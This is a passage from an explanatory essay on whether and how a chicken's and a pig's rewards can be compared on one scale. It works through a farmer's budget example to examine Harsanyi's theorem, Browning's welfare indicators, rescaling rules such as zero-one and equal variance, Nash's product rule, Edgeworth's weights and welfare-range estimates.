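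The third assumption means the observer's value for an option depends only on the two animals' utilities. Leaving the money with the chicken gives utilities of 4 for her and 0 for the pig, and moving it gives 1 and 4. A coin toss between the two options gives expected utilities of 2.5 and 2. Because the observer also uses expected utility, the observer's value for the coin toss must be halfway between the values for the two options. For other odds and other pairs of options, the value must be the average weighted by the probabilities, and only a weighted sum of the animals' utilities, plus a constant, always meets this condition.

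If we also assume that the observer approves of anything that helps one animal without harming the other, a and b must both be positive. Moving the money changes W by 4b − 3a, so it is an improvement if a/b is below 4/3. The ratio a/b is the exchange rate w, and any positive value satisfies the theorem. Doubling every number on the chicken's list and halving a leaves the ranking unchanged. Harsanyi needed comparisons from outside the theorem, such as those we make by imagination, to give the weights a meaning.

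Amartya Sen raised a further objection, which applies even to a single animal. The theorem uses utilities that represent choices between gambles, and these may not be proportional to welfare. Suppose the chicken's welfare in the four kinds of housing is 0, 1, 9 and 16, and she avoids risk by maximising the expected square root of her welfare. Her choices between gambles then give the familiar utilities of 0, 1, 3 and 4. Losing the run lowers her utility by three quarters of the difference between her best and worst housing, but it lowers her welfare by 15/16 of that difference. No weighted sum of the animals' utilities would then be a sum of their welfare.

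### When simplicity can decide

A claim that we can't prove from the evidence may still be true. List (2003), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy, which the debate often confuses. Evidence *underdetermines* a claim if it is consistent with the claim but doesn't imply it. The claim is *indeterminate* if there is also no fact that makes it, or one of its rivals, true. Jevons wrote about a difference between minds that we could never discover, which suggests underdetermination without indeterminacy, because the difference would have to exist for us to be unable to discover it.

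List argues that neither idea makes comparisons impossible, and draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and both translations fit everything the speaker says if other dictionary entries are adjusted to match. Translators still choose "rabbit". Coakley's *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* also argues against the view that comparisons are impossible, and treats the difficulty as one of knowledge.

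Suppose two people make the same choices and have the same facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity. The simplest hypothesis is that they feel the same. The rival hypothesis, that one of them feels everything a thousand times as strongly, fits the evidence just as well but adds a difference that explains nothing. Harsanyi called such a hidden difference "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". We could therefore reject the rival on grounds of scientific method, even if we doubted that there was a fact about whose feelings were stronger. A sceptic would answer that we have no reason to assume either hypothesis.

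Choices alone aren't enough for this argument, even if they include gambles. List shows that we also need some observable response, which we can call g, and the assumption that everyone converts changes in utility into that response in the same way:

g(x, y) = ψ(u(x) − u(y)), with the same increasing function ψ for everyone

Suppose that moving a chicken from the outdoor run to the cage with a perch produces the same response as moving a pig from the straw pen to the bare group pen. If ψ is the same for both animals, the chicken's loss of 3 matches the pig's loss of 2, so w is 2/3 and the farmer should move the money. One match is enough to set w because choices between gambles have already fixed the proportions within each list. But the data fit equally well if we multiply the chicken's utilities by ten and assume that she shows a tenth as much response per unit, and w then becomes 6.7.

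For two hens of the same strain, simplicity is a good reason to reject that kind of adjustment. It is a much weaker reason for a chicken and a pig, because they already differ in their bodies, brains and behaviour, so a difference in how strongly they feel would hardly be gratuitous. It is also unclear what "the same conversion" means for them. Equal feelings could go with equal rises in beats per minute or with equal percentage rises, but not with both. A resting chicken's heart beats about 300 times a minute and a resting pig's about 75, so a rise of 30 beats per minute is 10% for the chicken and 40% for the pig.

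Whether setting w to 1 is the simplest choice depends on how we wrote the lists. If we double the chicken's numbers, the same hypothesis about the two animals has a w of ½. List also describes how to compare utilities without any measured response, by stipulating that certain states, such as being deprived and being satisfied, count the same for everyone. This amounts to a rescaling rule, and Robbins could accept it as an openly ethical assumption.

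### Two explanations for every difference

Browning applies underdetermination to the measurements that welfare scientists make. In her example of two otters, Paddy's score of 200 for the yabbies may be twice Sneezy's 100 because Paddy feels more, shows it more, or both. Individuals of the same species often react differently to the same event, and people differ in how much pain they can bear and how much they show.

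She does rule out the possibility that the otters hate yabbies and that their apparent signs of pleasure express that hatred. An animal that approached what it hated and avoided what it loved would be unlikely to survive. From this we can infer whether an experience is good or bad, but not how intense it is.

To get further, we have to hold one of the two explanations fixed. Browning considers two assumptions that would do this and applies them to the otters' full ranges of scores, which are 15 to 350 for Paddy and 2 to 180 for Sneezy.

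| Assumption | What it means | Result for the yabbies |
|---|---|---|
| Similar capacity | The best and worst experiences are equally intense for both otters | Each is about 55% of the way from worst to best, so they enjoy them about equally |
| Similar response | A given score reflects the same feeling in both otters | Paddy enjoys them twice as much |

It is reasonable to assume that animals have a similar capacity for feeling if they have similar brain structures for producing feelings, or if they evolved under similar pressures. The structures that generate pleasant and unpleasant feelings appear to have a common origin, at least across mammals. Hormones and early experience also matter because they affect how an animal's brain develops.

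The assumption of similar response is more reasonable for some indicators than for others. Heart rate is under fairly direct physiological control, so its link to feeling may be much the same in many species. The link between behaviour and feeling varies more. A mouse that urinates in a new place is marking it with scent, while a rat that does so is afraid. Prey animals often keep quiet when in pain, because crying out would show predators that they are weak. So if a pig squeals and a chicken doesn't, that is poor evidence that the pig is suffering more.

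Browning suggests a way to choose between the two assumptions. If Paddy's scores are higher than Sneezy's on many different indicators, she probably feels more. If she scores higher on some and lower on others, the indicators probably vary, and similar capacity is the better assumption. This works only if the indicators are independent. If one excitable brain region drives her voice, heart rate and hormones, all three will be high for the same reason and should count as one piece of evidence. Researchers can test for a shared cause by tracing the pathways and checking whether the indicators rise and fall together.

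If two animals have similar scores across a wide range of good and bad conditions, we can assume both that they feel similarly and that they show their feelings similarly. Otherwise, a difference in how they show their feelings would have to exactly cancel out a difference in what they feel, which Browning expects to be rare.

She concludes that we can often justify comparisons within a species but usually not between distantly related species. Lions and lungfish probably don't share enough indicators, and their feelings may differ greatly in intensity. Chickens and pigs are more closely related, but it still isn't easy to defend the assumption that they share enough indicators or that their feelings are similarly intense. Assuming similar capacity would give a w of 2.5 if the four kinds of housing covered each animal's full range, but we have no reason to think that a chicken can't feel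 better than it does in an outdoor run or worse than it does in a bare cage.

Where neither assumption holds, Browning suggests a different ethical rule. We could agree to treat each animal's best possible welfare as equally important, even if one animal feels more. Or we could make only changes that leave nobody worse off, but that rule would block the farmer's move because the chicken would lose. She adds that we only need enough confidence for the decision at hand, and that researchers should state which assumption they made so that others can correct it later. None of this gives the farmer a value for w, but it shows what kind of biological evidence would count.

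### Wanting, liking and prediction

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that we have to say what we are comparing before we ask whether a comparison is possible. That article compares the strength of people's preferences, while Browning compares the intensity of feelings. A reward function may describe neither. If it is only a device for predicting behaviour, then 0, 1, 3, 4 and 0, 2, 6, 8 predict the same behaviour. We can compare the chicken's 3 with the pig's 4 as numerals, but, like a house number and a page number, they don't measure the same thing. On this view, w is indeterminate, so better instruments would not help us find its value.

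If the numbers are meant to represent how strongly an animal feels, there may well be a fact about which animal's feeling is stronger. A pig with a broken leg seems to feel worse than a chicken with a dusty perch, and this doesn't seem to depend on how anyone assigns the numbers. But this intuition doesn't show that every pair of feelings has an exact ratio. It could be a fact that the pig feels worse without there being a fact about whether it feels 40 or 50 times worse.

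Even if there is an exact ratio, behaviour may not reliably indicate it. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, warned that the satisfaction we get from something isn't always proportional to how strongly we desired it. One reason is that people expect satisfactions that don't arrive. He also quoted Henry Sidgwick, who didn't judge his pleasures to be greater in proportion to how strongly they moved him to act.

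Neuroscientists later found that wanting and liking can occur separately in animals. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson report using a toxin to remove up to 99% of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. Rats treated this way stop eating and will starve unless someone feeds them. But when the researchers put sweet and bitter liquids directly into their mouths, the rats licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter quinine, as healthy rats do. They could also learn to dislike a new taste, and a drug that makes food more pleasant to ordinary rats increased their positive reactions.

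A reward function inferred from how these rats behaved around food would have given sugar a reward close to zero, yet their facial reactions suggested that they liked it as much as ever. The experiment shows that how much an animal does to get something and how it reacts on getting it can depend on different brain systems. It doesn't prove that the rats felt pleasure, because rats whose forebrain has been disconnected from the brainstem show similar facial reactions, perhaps without any feeling.

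The chicken's loss of 3 is inferred from her choices, so it measures wanting rather than liking. Suppose she wants the run 3 units more than the cage with a perch but, once there, likes it only 1 unit more. If the pig's wanting and liking match, the threshold for w rises from 4/3 to 4, and moving the money becomes much easier to justify. Even if we had the right exchange rate for wanting, it might be wrong for liking.

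The problem remains if we measure welfare by something other than feelings. If we compared health, we would have to decide whether a lion with a kidney infection is worse off than a lungfish with an injured fin, which Browning thinks is no easier than comparing feelings. If we compared how far each animal's preferences are satisfied, we would still need to know whether one species can want things more strongly than another.

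### What would change each answer

The positions lead to different advice for the farmer, and different evidence would change it.

| Position | The chicken and the pig | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robbins | Choose w on ethical grounds and say so | A test of one animal's satisfaction against another's that doesn't assume equal readings mean equal satisfaction |
| Harsanyi | w is a fact, which we can estimate better for the pig than for the chicken | A cause of stronger feelings in people that pigs have and chickens lack, or the reverse |
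| List | Choices don't settle w, but a shared response might | Evidence for or against the two species converting feelings into that response in the same way |
| Browning | Direct comparison is probably not yet justified | Discovery of how brains produce intense feelings, and whether both species do it in the same way |
| Reward is only a device for prediction | No value of w is correct | Evidence that the numbers track a state of the animal with a size of its own |

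Research on people may be the best place to start. Browning mentions work that links people's reports of how intense an experience is to their behaviour and brain activity. If such work identified a mechanism that sets the intensity of pain, and the same mechanism were found in pigs and chickens, anyone who accepted Harsanyi's or Browning's view would have a reason to narrow the range of plausible values for w. Robbins could still object that a rating of 8 out of 10 may not mean the same thing for two people, and the ratings alone don't prove that it does. But a doctor with one dose of painkiller and two patients will usually give it to the one who reports more pain, and most of us would accept that these reports are some evidence of who is suffering more.

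## What happens if every animal's rewards are rescaled by one rule?

A farmer who can't find out how strongly each animal feels could still apply the same standard to both lists. A *rescaling rule* is a fixed procedure for converting each animal's rewards into new numbers that we can add. Choosing a rule also sets the value of w, so the choice needs a justification. Some defenders give an ethical justification, of the kind Robbins asked economists to state openly, while others think the right rule follows from what a preference is.

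### Worst outcome 0, best outcome 1

The best-known recipe is the *zero-one rule*:

v(x) = (u(x) − worst) / (best − worst)

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) add the rescaled numbers across individuals and rank options by the total. The chicken's list becomes 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the pig's becomes 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Moving the money would lower the chicken's number by 0.75 and raise the pig's by 0.4, so the farmer should leave it with the chicken. The rule sets w to 2.5, because 4 chicken units and 10 pig units now both count as 1. Doubling the chicken's original numbers also doubles her range, so the result stays the same.

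Dhillon and Mertens weaken the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's proof that no reasonable method can turn individual rankings into a social one. They apply the weaker conditions to preferences over lotteries and show that only relative utilitarianism satisfies them. The main change is to Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which makes society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens let society's ranking also depend on how intense individuals' preferences are.

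The philosopher Daniel Hausman reached the same rule without appealing to fairness. In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995), he examines the view that a person's welfare is how fully their preferences are satisfied. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their own rankings, none of their preferences is satisfied, so Jill's cannot be less satisfied than Ira's. Anyone who insists that Jill is worse off must be judging welfare by something else, such as pain. The same reasoning applies at the top. Comparing people between these extremes requires preferences with definite proportions and a definite best and worst, because otherwise everyone is infinitely far from both ends. Hausman concludes that anyone who takes the preference view literally must use the zero-one rule.

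Hausman didn't recommend using this rule, though. He thought its verdicts conflict with our beliefs about who is better off. For example, the rule covers everything a person has conceived of, so someone good at imagining bliss comes out worse off than an unimaginative neighbour in the same circumstances. He took this conflict as a reason to reject the preference view. In a critical note on *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replied that his arguments for the rule fail. She added that if a theory of welfare must permit ethically acceptable comparisons, as Hausman requires, other plausible theories face difficulties too.

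Hausman's version is hard to apply to the farm because we would need to know the best and worst things a chicken can conceive of, and nobody does. We can't use the four kinds of housing instead, because they are only what the farmer can offer, and Hausman explicitly separates his rule from one that rescales the feasible options.

The zero-one rule also ignores feelings, which some people care about most. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, imagines two people who each have the life they would choose over any other, though one is depressed and the other happy. The rule counts them as equally well off. Similarly, if a drug dulled everything a pig felt without changing its choices, its range would still count as 1.

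### Giving every list the same spread

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that the zero-one rule is only one of many symmetrical recipes. We could equally well set the worst option to 0 and make the values of all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several such recipes and favour one that makes the *variance* the same for everyone. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. To equalise it, we divide each list by its standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance:

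v(x) = (u(x) − mean) / σ

The chicken's mean is 2, and her four rewards lie 2, 1, 1 and 2 away from it. The squares of these distances average 2.5, so σ is 1.58, and dividing her loss of 3 by σ gives 1.90. The pig's mean is 5 and its squared distances average 13, so its σ is 3.61 and its gain of 4 becomes 1.11. The chicken's loss is still larger than the pig's gain, so the farmer should again leave the money with the chicken.

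The argument for equalizing variance is that it gives every animal an "equal say". Suppose one hen's rewards for four kinds of housing are 0, 0, 4 and 4, and another's are 0, 2, 2 and 4. Both have a range of 4, so the zero-one rule divides both lists by 4. If the farmer must choose between two kinds of housing picked at random, the gap between their rescaled rewards averages 0.67 for the first hen and 0.50 for the second, so the first hen has more influence over a typical decision. Dividing by the standard deviation instead takes into account the middle of each list as well as its ends.

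| What the rule makes equal | Chicken's loss | Pig's gain | Exchange rate w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (zero-one) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus worst (equivalent to Sen's example) | 1.50 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation (equal variance) | 1.90 | 1.11 | 2.3 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Average gap between two conditions | 1.29 | 0.75 | 2.3 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal definitions of "equal say". With reasonable axioms, the first can lead to equal range, equal variance or equal distance from the median, and the second to equal variance or an equal average gap. They tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best of these rules because it is the only one that appears under both definitions. It also gives them a reply to Hausman, since it is a second way to compare preferences using only the preferences themselves.

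All five rows of the table give a w above 4/3, but they are not independent evidence that the chicken loses more. Each row uses a measure of how spread out a list is, and the pig's numbers are at least twice as spread out as the chicken's by all five measures.

### One more kind of housing

The spread of a list depends on what is on it. Suppose researchers also test the chicken in a cramped transport crate and find that the crate gives her a reward of −8. Her other rewards stay the same, and the farmer has no plan to use the crate.

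| | Chicken's loss | Pig's gain | Should the farmer move the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one, without the crate | 0.75 | 0.40 | No |
| Zero-one, with the crate | 0.25 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Equal variance, without the crate | 1.90 | 1.11 | No |
| Equal variance, with the crate | 0.71 | 1.11 | Yes |

Under the zero-one rule, adding a condition more than 3.5 units worse than the bare cage reverses the result. Adding one with a reward above 7.5 also reverses it, even if that condition is a woodland range the hen will never see. Removing a condition matters too, as it did with neurons that adapt to the rewards on offer. Without the outdoor paddock, the pig's gain grows from 0.40 to 0.67.

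A list can also change without anyone discovering anything new. If the researchers distinguish three almost identical versions of each of the pig's two group pens, the pig's list has eight entries and its gain under equal variance rises from 1.11 to 1.51. Such copies don't affect the result under the zero-one rule. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses "cloning indifference" as one of its tests for rules of this kind.

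Dhillon and Mertens accept that other options have to matter. If we know only what each individual prefers, we can tell that a preference is strong only by comparing it with that individual's other preferences. This is a good reply to someone who wants a rule with no background list, but it doesn't help the farmer choose a list.

The rule could rescale rewards over only the options in the decision at hand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such rules *narrow* and prove that they can lead to circular choices. Suppose a hen, a pig and a goat share a barn that can have one of three layouts. The hen ranks them A, B, C, the pig B, C, A, and the goat C, A, B. When only two layouts are available, the zero-one rule scores each animal's preferred one 1 and the other 0, however much the animal cares, so it amounts to a majority vote. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so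 a farmer following the rule could pay for three renovations and end up with the original layout.

*Broad* rules use one scale for every decision and let an animal have more at stake in one decision than in another, which a narrow zero-one rule doesn't. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would average the variance over all the sets of options the decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each set was before any evidence. For the farm, this means deciding how likely transport crates and woodland ranges are to be among the options. Someone who mostly pictures industrial farms will use a different w from someone who also pictures sanctuaries, even if they agree about everything the chicken and the pig have ever done.

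### An insect's range and a human's

Even with a complete list for every animal, the zero-one rule gives each animal's whole range the same weight. One commenter discussing Hausman's article on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that a bacterium going from its worst state to its best would count as much as a human doing the same. The objection is stronger with an insect, since it is easier to believe that a fly has preferences. If a million flies each gained a hundredth of their range, the total would be 10,000, which would outweigh moving 9,999 people from the worst lives they could have to the best.

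Rescaling every animal's rewards to run from 0 to 1 most favors animals with few preferences. If a fly ranks only two outcomes, sugar and no sugar, then every drop of sugar counts as 1. A person can rank thousands of outcomes, from torture to a long and happy life, so a good meal might count as 0.001. Rescaling to equal variance doesn't fix this, because it gives the fly's two outcomes the same standard deviation as the person's thousands.

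A defender can reply, as another commenter does about bacteria, that the comparison applies only to beings with preferences that matter morally. That may exclude bacteria, but the problem remains for any insect that qualifies. The same commenter suspects that the fault lies with utilitarianism, because it is hard to see how else to compare preferences. This suspicion has some merit, because to say that the fly's range is smaller than ours, we have to believe that its best and worst states differ less in some respect that its preferences don't capture, such as how intensely it feels. Anyone who makes that objection is no longer relying on preferences alone.

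The other reply is that equal ranges give each animal an equal say, without implying anything about intensity. In an election, a voter who barely cares has as much say as one whose livelihood is at stake, and we don't think counting votes measures who will gain more. On this interpretation, the farmer who applies the zero-one rule gives the chicken and the pig equal influence but doesn't learn whose welfare would change more.

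Giving animals equal say is a coherent position, but it needs its own defence. We give people equal votes partly because they can speak for themselves and because we don't trust officials to judge whose interests are stronger. Neither reason applies easily to a hen, whose owner decides everything for her. Equal say is also easier to accept for ethical theories, because the decision-maker multiplies each theory's score by their credence in it, so a theory they think very unlikely has little effect. The zero-one rule for animals doesn't include a weight like credence.

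### Multiplying gains over a baseline

The next rule avoids choosing units by multiplying the animals' gains instead of adding them. It takes its name from the mathematician John Nash:

N = (u_chicken − b_chicken) × (u_pig − b_pig)

Here b is each animal's baseline, the point from which we measure its gains. If we double the chicken's list and her baseline, N doubles for every option, so the ranking stays the same. We can therefore apply the rule without a value of w. The rule treats equal proportional changes as equally important, so doubling one animal's gain exactly makes up for halving another's.

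If each animal's baseline is the worst of its four kinds of housing, N is 4 × 0 = 0 before the move and 1 × 4 = 4 after it, so the farmer should move the money. This is the opposite of the choice under the zero-one and equal-variance rules. The result comes entirely from the pig's zero. As long as the pig is in the stall, N is 0 whatever the chicken has, and it would still be 0 with ten thousand chickens in perfect comfort. Any option that lifts every animal even slightly above its baseline beats any option that leaves one animal there.

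A lower baseline removes this extreme priority. If we measure the pig's gains from a point d units below the stall, N is 4d before the move and 4 + d after it. The move is an improvement if d is below 4/3 and a mistake if it is above. The decision would therefore be reversed if the farmer discovered a pen 2 units worse for the pig than the stall. The farmer now has to determine where each animal's baseline lies instead of how large its units are, and this can't be determined from choices either.

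Using the current situation as the baseline would be less arbitrary, but the chicken would then have a gain of −3 if the farmer moved the money, and the rule can't rank options that put an animal below its baseline. This limit is reasonable in bargaining, where the formula originated, because either party can refuse a deal that makes it worse off, but a chicken can't refuse. A rule that always protects what she already has would also protect any animal that happens to be well housed today.

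Multiplying the gains also leaves open how much weight each animal should get. We could square the chicken's gain before multiplying, and the ranking would still not depend on her units. Leaving both gains unsquared gives the two animals equal influence, and that choice needs the same sort of justification as giving them equal ranges.

### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881, Edgeworth proposed a unit that is supposed to exist in every mind, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He counted this increase as equal for everyone, which he called "a first principle incapable of proof". Nobody can taste the difference, for example, between 2 spoons of sugar in a coffee and 1.9999. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng points out that someone might be indifferent between 2 spoons and 1.95, and between 1.95 and 1.9, yet prefer 2 to 1.9.

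We can divide each animal's rewards by δ, the smallest difference in reward that the animal notices, to get a number of steps. Then w is δ_pig/δ_chicken. Suppose δ is 0.25 for the chicken and 0.5 for the pig, each in its own units. The chicken then loses 12 steps and the pig gains 8, so the farmer should leave the money where it is. If δ is also 0.25 for the pig, the pig gains 16 steps and the farmer should move the money. Adding a transport crate to the chicken's list changes neither count, which is an advantage over the rules based on spread.

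Ng derives Edgeworth's principle from an assumption about majorities. He assumes that, for a group with an even number of members, an option is better for society if at least half of them prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Suppose a change makes half the group better off and the other half worse off, each by an amount just too small to notice. If the gains were slightly larger, half the group would notice and the change would be an improvement, while if the losses were slightly larger, it would be a change for the worse. The original change lies between these two cases, so it must leave society's welfare the same.

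We can apply this twice to two hens and two pigs. The first change raises both hens by one such step and lowers both pigs by one. The second raises the first hen and the first pig by one step and lowers the second hen and the second pig by one. After both changes, the first hen is two steps up, the second pig is two steps down, and the other two animals are where they began. Neither change affects society's welfare, so two steps for a hen must count the same as two steps for a pig.

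The assumption is attractive for people, whose thresholds for pleasure we expect to be similar. Applied to hens and pigs, it means that a gain the hens barely notice outweighs any loss the pigs don't notice. The faintest pleasure a mind can register might be equally faint in every mind, or one species might register only large changes. Ng's argument doesn't help us decide between these possibilities, because its assumption about majorities already presupposes the answer.

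An animal can show that it notices a difference only by choosing the better option more often than chance. If we count a difference as noticed when the animal chooses the better option 75% of the time, each step in a softmax model is about 1.1λ. Counting steps therefore amounts to assuming that animals have equal choice noise, which raises the same difficulties over eyesight and attention.

Dividing each individual's utility by their threshold before adding the utilities together gives more weight to those who notice finer differences. The economists Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa took up this idea in their 2019 article *Perception-theoretic foundations of weighted Utilitarianism*. Such weights can favour one species or one group of people over another, and Edgeworth had already endorsed both possibilities.

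### Edgeworth's weights for apes, classes and sexes

Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs how he did it. In 1877, Edgeworth wrote the pleasure of any sentient being as:

pleasure = k × (f(y) − f(β))

Here y is the amount of stimulus, β is the smallest amount that gives any pleasure, f is a function that rises ever more slowly, and k is the being's capacity for pleasure. He wanted to divide a fixed stock of resources to maximize total pleasure. If f is a logarithm, each being should get a share in proportion to its k, so a pig with twice a chicken's capacity would get two thirds of a stock divided between them.

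Edgeworth thought that k depended on a being's place in the "order of evolution". He wrote that under sound utilitarianism, Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, was never meant "to count for one". He believed that a hundred philosophers would produce more happiness than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but noted that the food for a hundred monkeys might not feed twenty philosophers. Each philosopher would then have to be more than five times as happy as a monkey for feeding the philosophers to produce more happiness.

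He applied the same k to people. In his 1877 book he was fairly cautious, and saw no reason for unequal shares among what he called the "modern Aryan races". Two years later he argued that differences in capacity justified privileges of birth, talent and the male sex, and that the most advanced classes should receive the most education. He appealed to heredity to dismiss the objection that such differences come from education. He did think that even the least favoured class should have positive happiness, but according to Baccini this was for efficiency and political stability, not because he thought the poor had rights.

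Baccini argues that weighting species made it seem natural and scientific to weight classes and sexes too. The formula doesn't require this, since k could be equal for all people and lower for gorillas. But Edgeworth had not measured k for anyone. He admitted that it could only be judged roughly, and hoped that a future science of "hedonimetry" would do better. Meanwhile, he based the values on the social hierarchy he knew, which put educated men like himself near the top. Similarly, a farmer who assigns chickens a low k without measuring it benefits from the answer.

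### When do two utilities share a unit?

The rules so far start from a recipe. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start by asking what it would mean for two utilities to be in the same unit. Their answer uses a family of changes to the state of the world, which we can think of as doses. A dose of size t turns state x into a new state φ_t(x). A dose of zero changes nothing, and a dose of 2 followed by a dose of 3 has the same effect as a dose of 5. Utilities are comparable if some family of doses adds the same amount to each of them from every starting point:

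u_chicken(φ_t(x)) = u_chicken(x) + t and u_pig(φ_t(x)) = u_pig(x) + t

The state x describes the whole farm, so a single dose can affect the chicken and the pig differently. Because we can describe the doses without mentioning anyone's preferences, Caradonna and Raines regard them as an objective standard of measurement. They prove that a planner who uses only comparisons of this kind, and who otherwise satisfies standard conditions such as treating individuals alike, must rank options by the sum of the utilities. They don't claim that these utilities reflect what anyone feels. Their definition specifies when a planner can consistently treat the numbers as having a common unit.

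A measure that seems to be shared across individuals can fail this test. In one of their examples, a government chooses between two taxes that raise the same revenue from three households. If it measures each household's loss in money at the same reference prices and adds up the losses, it chooses the second tax. But no family of doses raises all three of these money measures equally. The logarithms of the measures do share a unit, and if the government adds those instead, it chooses the first tax.

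For the farm, suppose the farmer assigns housing by a lottery in which every combination is possible, and each animal cares about its expected reward. A dose could then move probability from the worst combination, the bare cage and the stall, to a better one. Moving a probability of 0.01 to the outdoor run and the outdoor paddock raises the chicken's expected reward by 0.04 and the pig's by 0.10. If we treat these two rises as equal, 4 chicken units match 10 pig units, the same exchange rate as under the zero-one rule. Moving the probability to other combinations gives other exchange rates.

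| Where the dose moves probability to | Chicken's rise per 1% | Pig's rise per 1% | Exchange rate w | Should the farmer move the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor run and outdoor paddock | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.5 | No |
| Outdoor run and bare group pen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | Yes |
| Cage with perch and outdoor paddock | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | No |

All three doses satisfy the definition. Each corresponds to a different set of weights in Harsanyi's sum, which his theorem left open.

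Another kind of dose multiplies the chance of everything except the worst combination. If all those chances rise by 10%, each animal's expected gain over its worst housing also rises by 10%, so the logarithm of each gain rises by the same amount, about 0.095. The logarithms therefore share a unit, and adding them ranks options the same way as multiplying the gains, which is Nash's rule with the worst housing as the baseline.

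Caradonna and Raines prove that for a sufficiently rich group of individuals who maximise expected utility, these two kinds of dose and their combinations are the only possibilities. If g is an individual's expected gain over the worst outcome, the comparable utilities have the form:

(1/a) × log(a × g + b), or g/b when a is 0

The number a is the same for everyone, while b can differ between individuals. When a is 0, the formula gives Harsanyi's weighted sum, and the zero-one rule is the special case in which each b is that individual's range. When b is 0, it gives Nash's rule. When both are positive, it gives Nash's rule with each baseline lowered by b/a. The formula excludes many other ways of transforming the animals' utilities before adding them, but it doesn't specify b, which affects the exchange rate or the baseline.

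### Do a chicken and a pig qualify?

Before applying this theorem to animals, we would have to check that they weigh outcomes by their probabilities, which takes experiments with gambles. There also has to be some change that every animal prefers, whatever the current state. For example, a chicken and a pig might share a barn where the farmer can adjust only the temperature. If one always wants it warmer and the other always wants it cooler, no change benefits both, so they have no common unit. If they are housed separately, the farmer can always improve something for each of them.

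Separate housing makes the definition too easy to satisfy. Caradonna and Raines's test requires that, at every state, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. For the chicken and the pig, we can always build such a change by combining a suitable improvement for the chicken with one for the pig. If someone doubles the chicken's list, we can halve her part of the change, and the lists pass again. Every positive value of w is therefore compatible with a common unit.

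The theorem about rich groups doesn't narrow this down, because it requires a group that is large and varied compared with the number of ways the state can change. A lottery over four layouts for a shared barn has three probabilities that can vary freely, so at least four animals with sufficiently different preferences are needed. With separate housing, each animal has its own four kinds of housing, so each extra animal adds one set of preferences but also three more free probabilities. Adding animals therefore never makes the group rich enough.

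Two hens who always share the same housing are a different case. Suppose their lists are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 0, 2, 6, 8. Any change that raises the first hen's reward by 1 raises the second's by 2, so these lists have no common unit. To get one, we have to rescale them until they differ by at most a constant, which gives the hens equal weight. But the equal weighting follows from the definition and would hold even if the second hen felt everything twice as strongly. If the farmer moves her to a separate barn, the original lists pass the test.

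## Can moral-weight estimates supply the missing factor?

The zero-one rule gives the chicken's whole range of rewards the same weight as the pig's. Someone who believes that a pig's feelings vary more widely could correct for this by multiplying each animal's rescaled rewards by its *welfare range*, the distance between the best and the worst welfare it can have at one time. The corrected numbers would share a unit, so the farmer could add them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has estimated welfare ranges for eleven farmed species in its Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The median estimates from 2023 are about 0.52 of the human range for a pig and 0.33 for a chicken.

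### What the project assumes

The project was meant to help charities compare work for animals with work for people. Many of them measure their results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, where one DALY is the loss of a year of healthy human life. To express a hen's gain in the same unit, we need to know how much welfare a hen can have compared with a person.

The researchers assume *hedonism*, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make up welfare. Under this view, an animal's welfare range is the difference in intensity between its best and worst feelings. They also assume *unitarianism*, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them, and they add up gains and losses as utilitarians do. For simplicity, they assume the best feelings are as far above neutral as the worst are below it. Someone who rejects unitarianism can still use the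 estimates to describe how intensely an animal can feel, but not directly as moral weights.

Rethink Priorities explains the conversion with invented figures. Suppose a hen's welfare range is 10% of a human's, so that human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and hen welfare from −5 to 5. In a conventional cage the average hen is halfway to her worst state, at −2.5, and in a cage-free barn she is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. Each year in the barn instead of the cage is therefore better by 1.25. A DALY equals 50 on this scale, so the change averts 0.025 DALYs per hen per year, and keeping forty hens in the barn instead of cages for a year would provide the same benefit as one year of healthy human life.

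A range of 0.33 compares how intense a chicken's and a person's feelings can be at a given moment. It doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens, because most people live far longer than chickens. An animal with a range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a person who lives to 80. The project also sets the top of the human scale at the average welfare of an average person in full health, not at the greatest pleasure anyone could feel. Lifespans don't affect the farmer's budget as long as the chicken and the pig would spend the same time in their new housing.

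### Turning traits into a range

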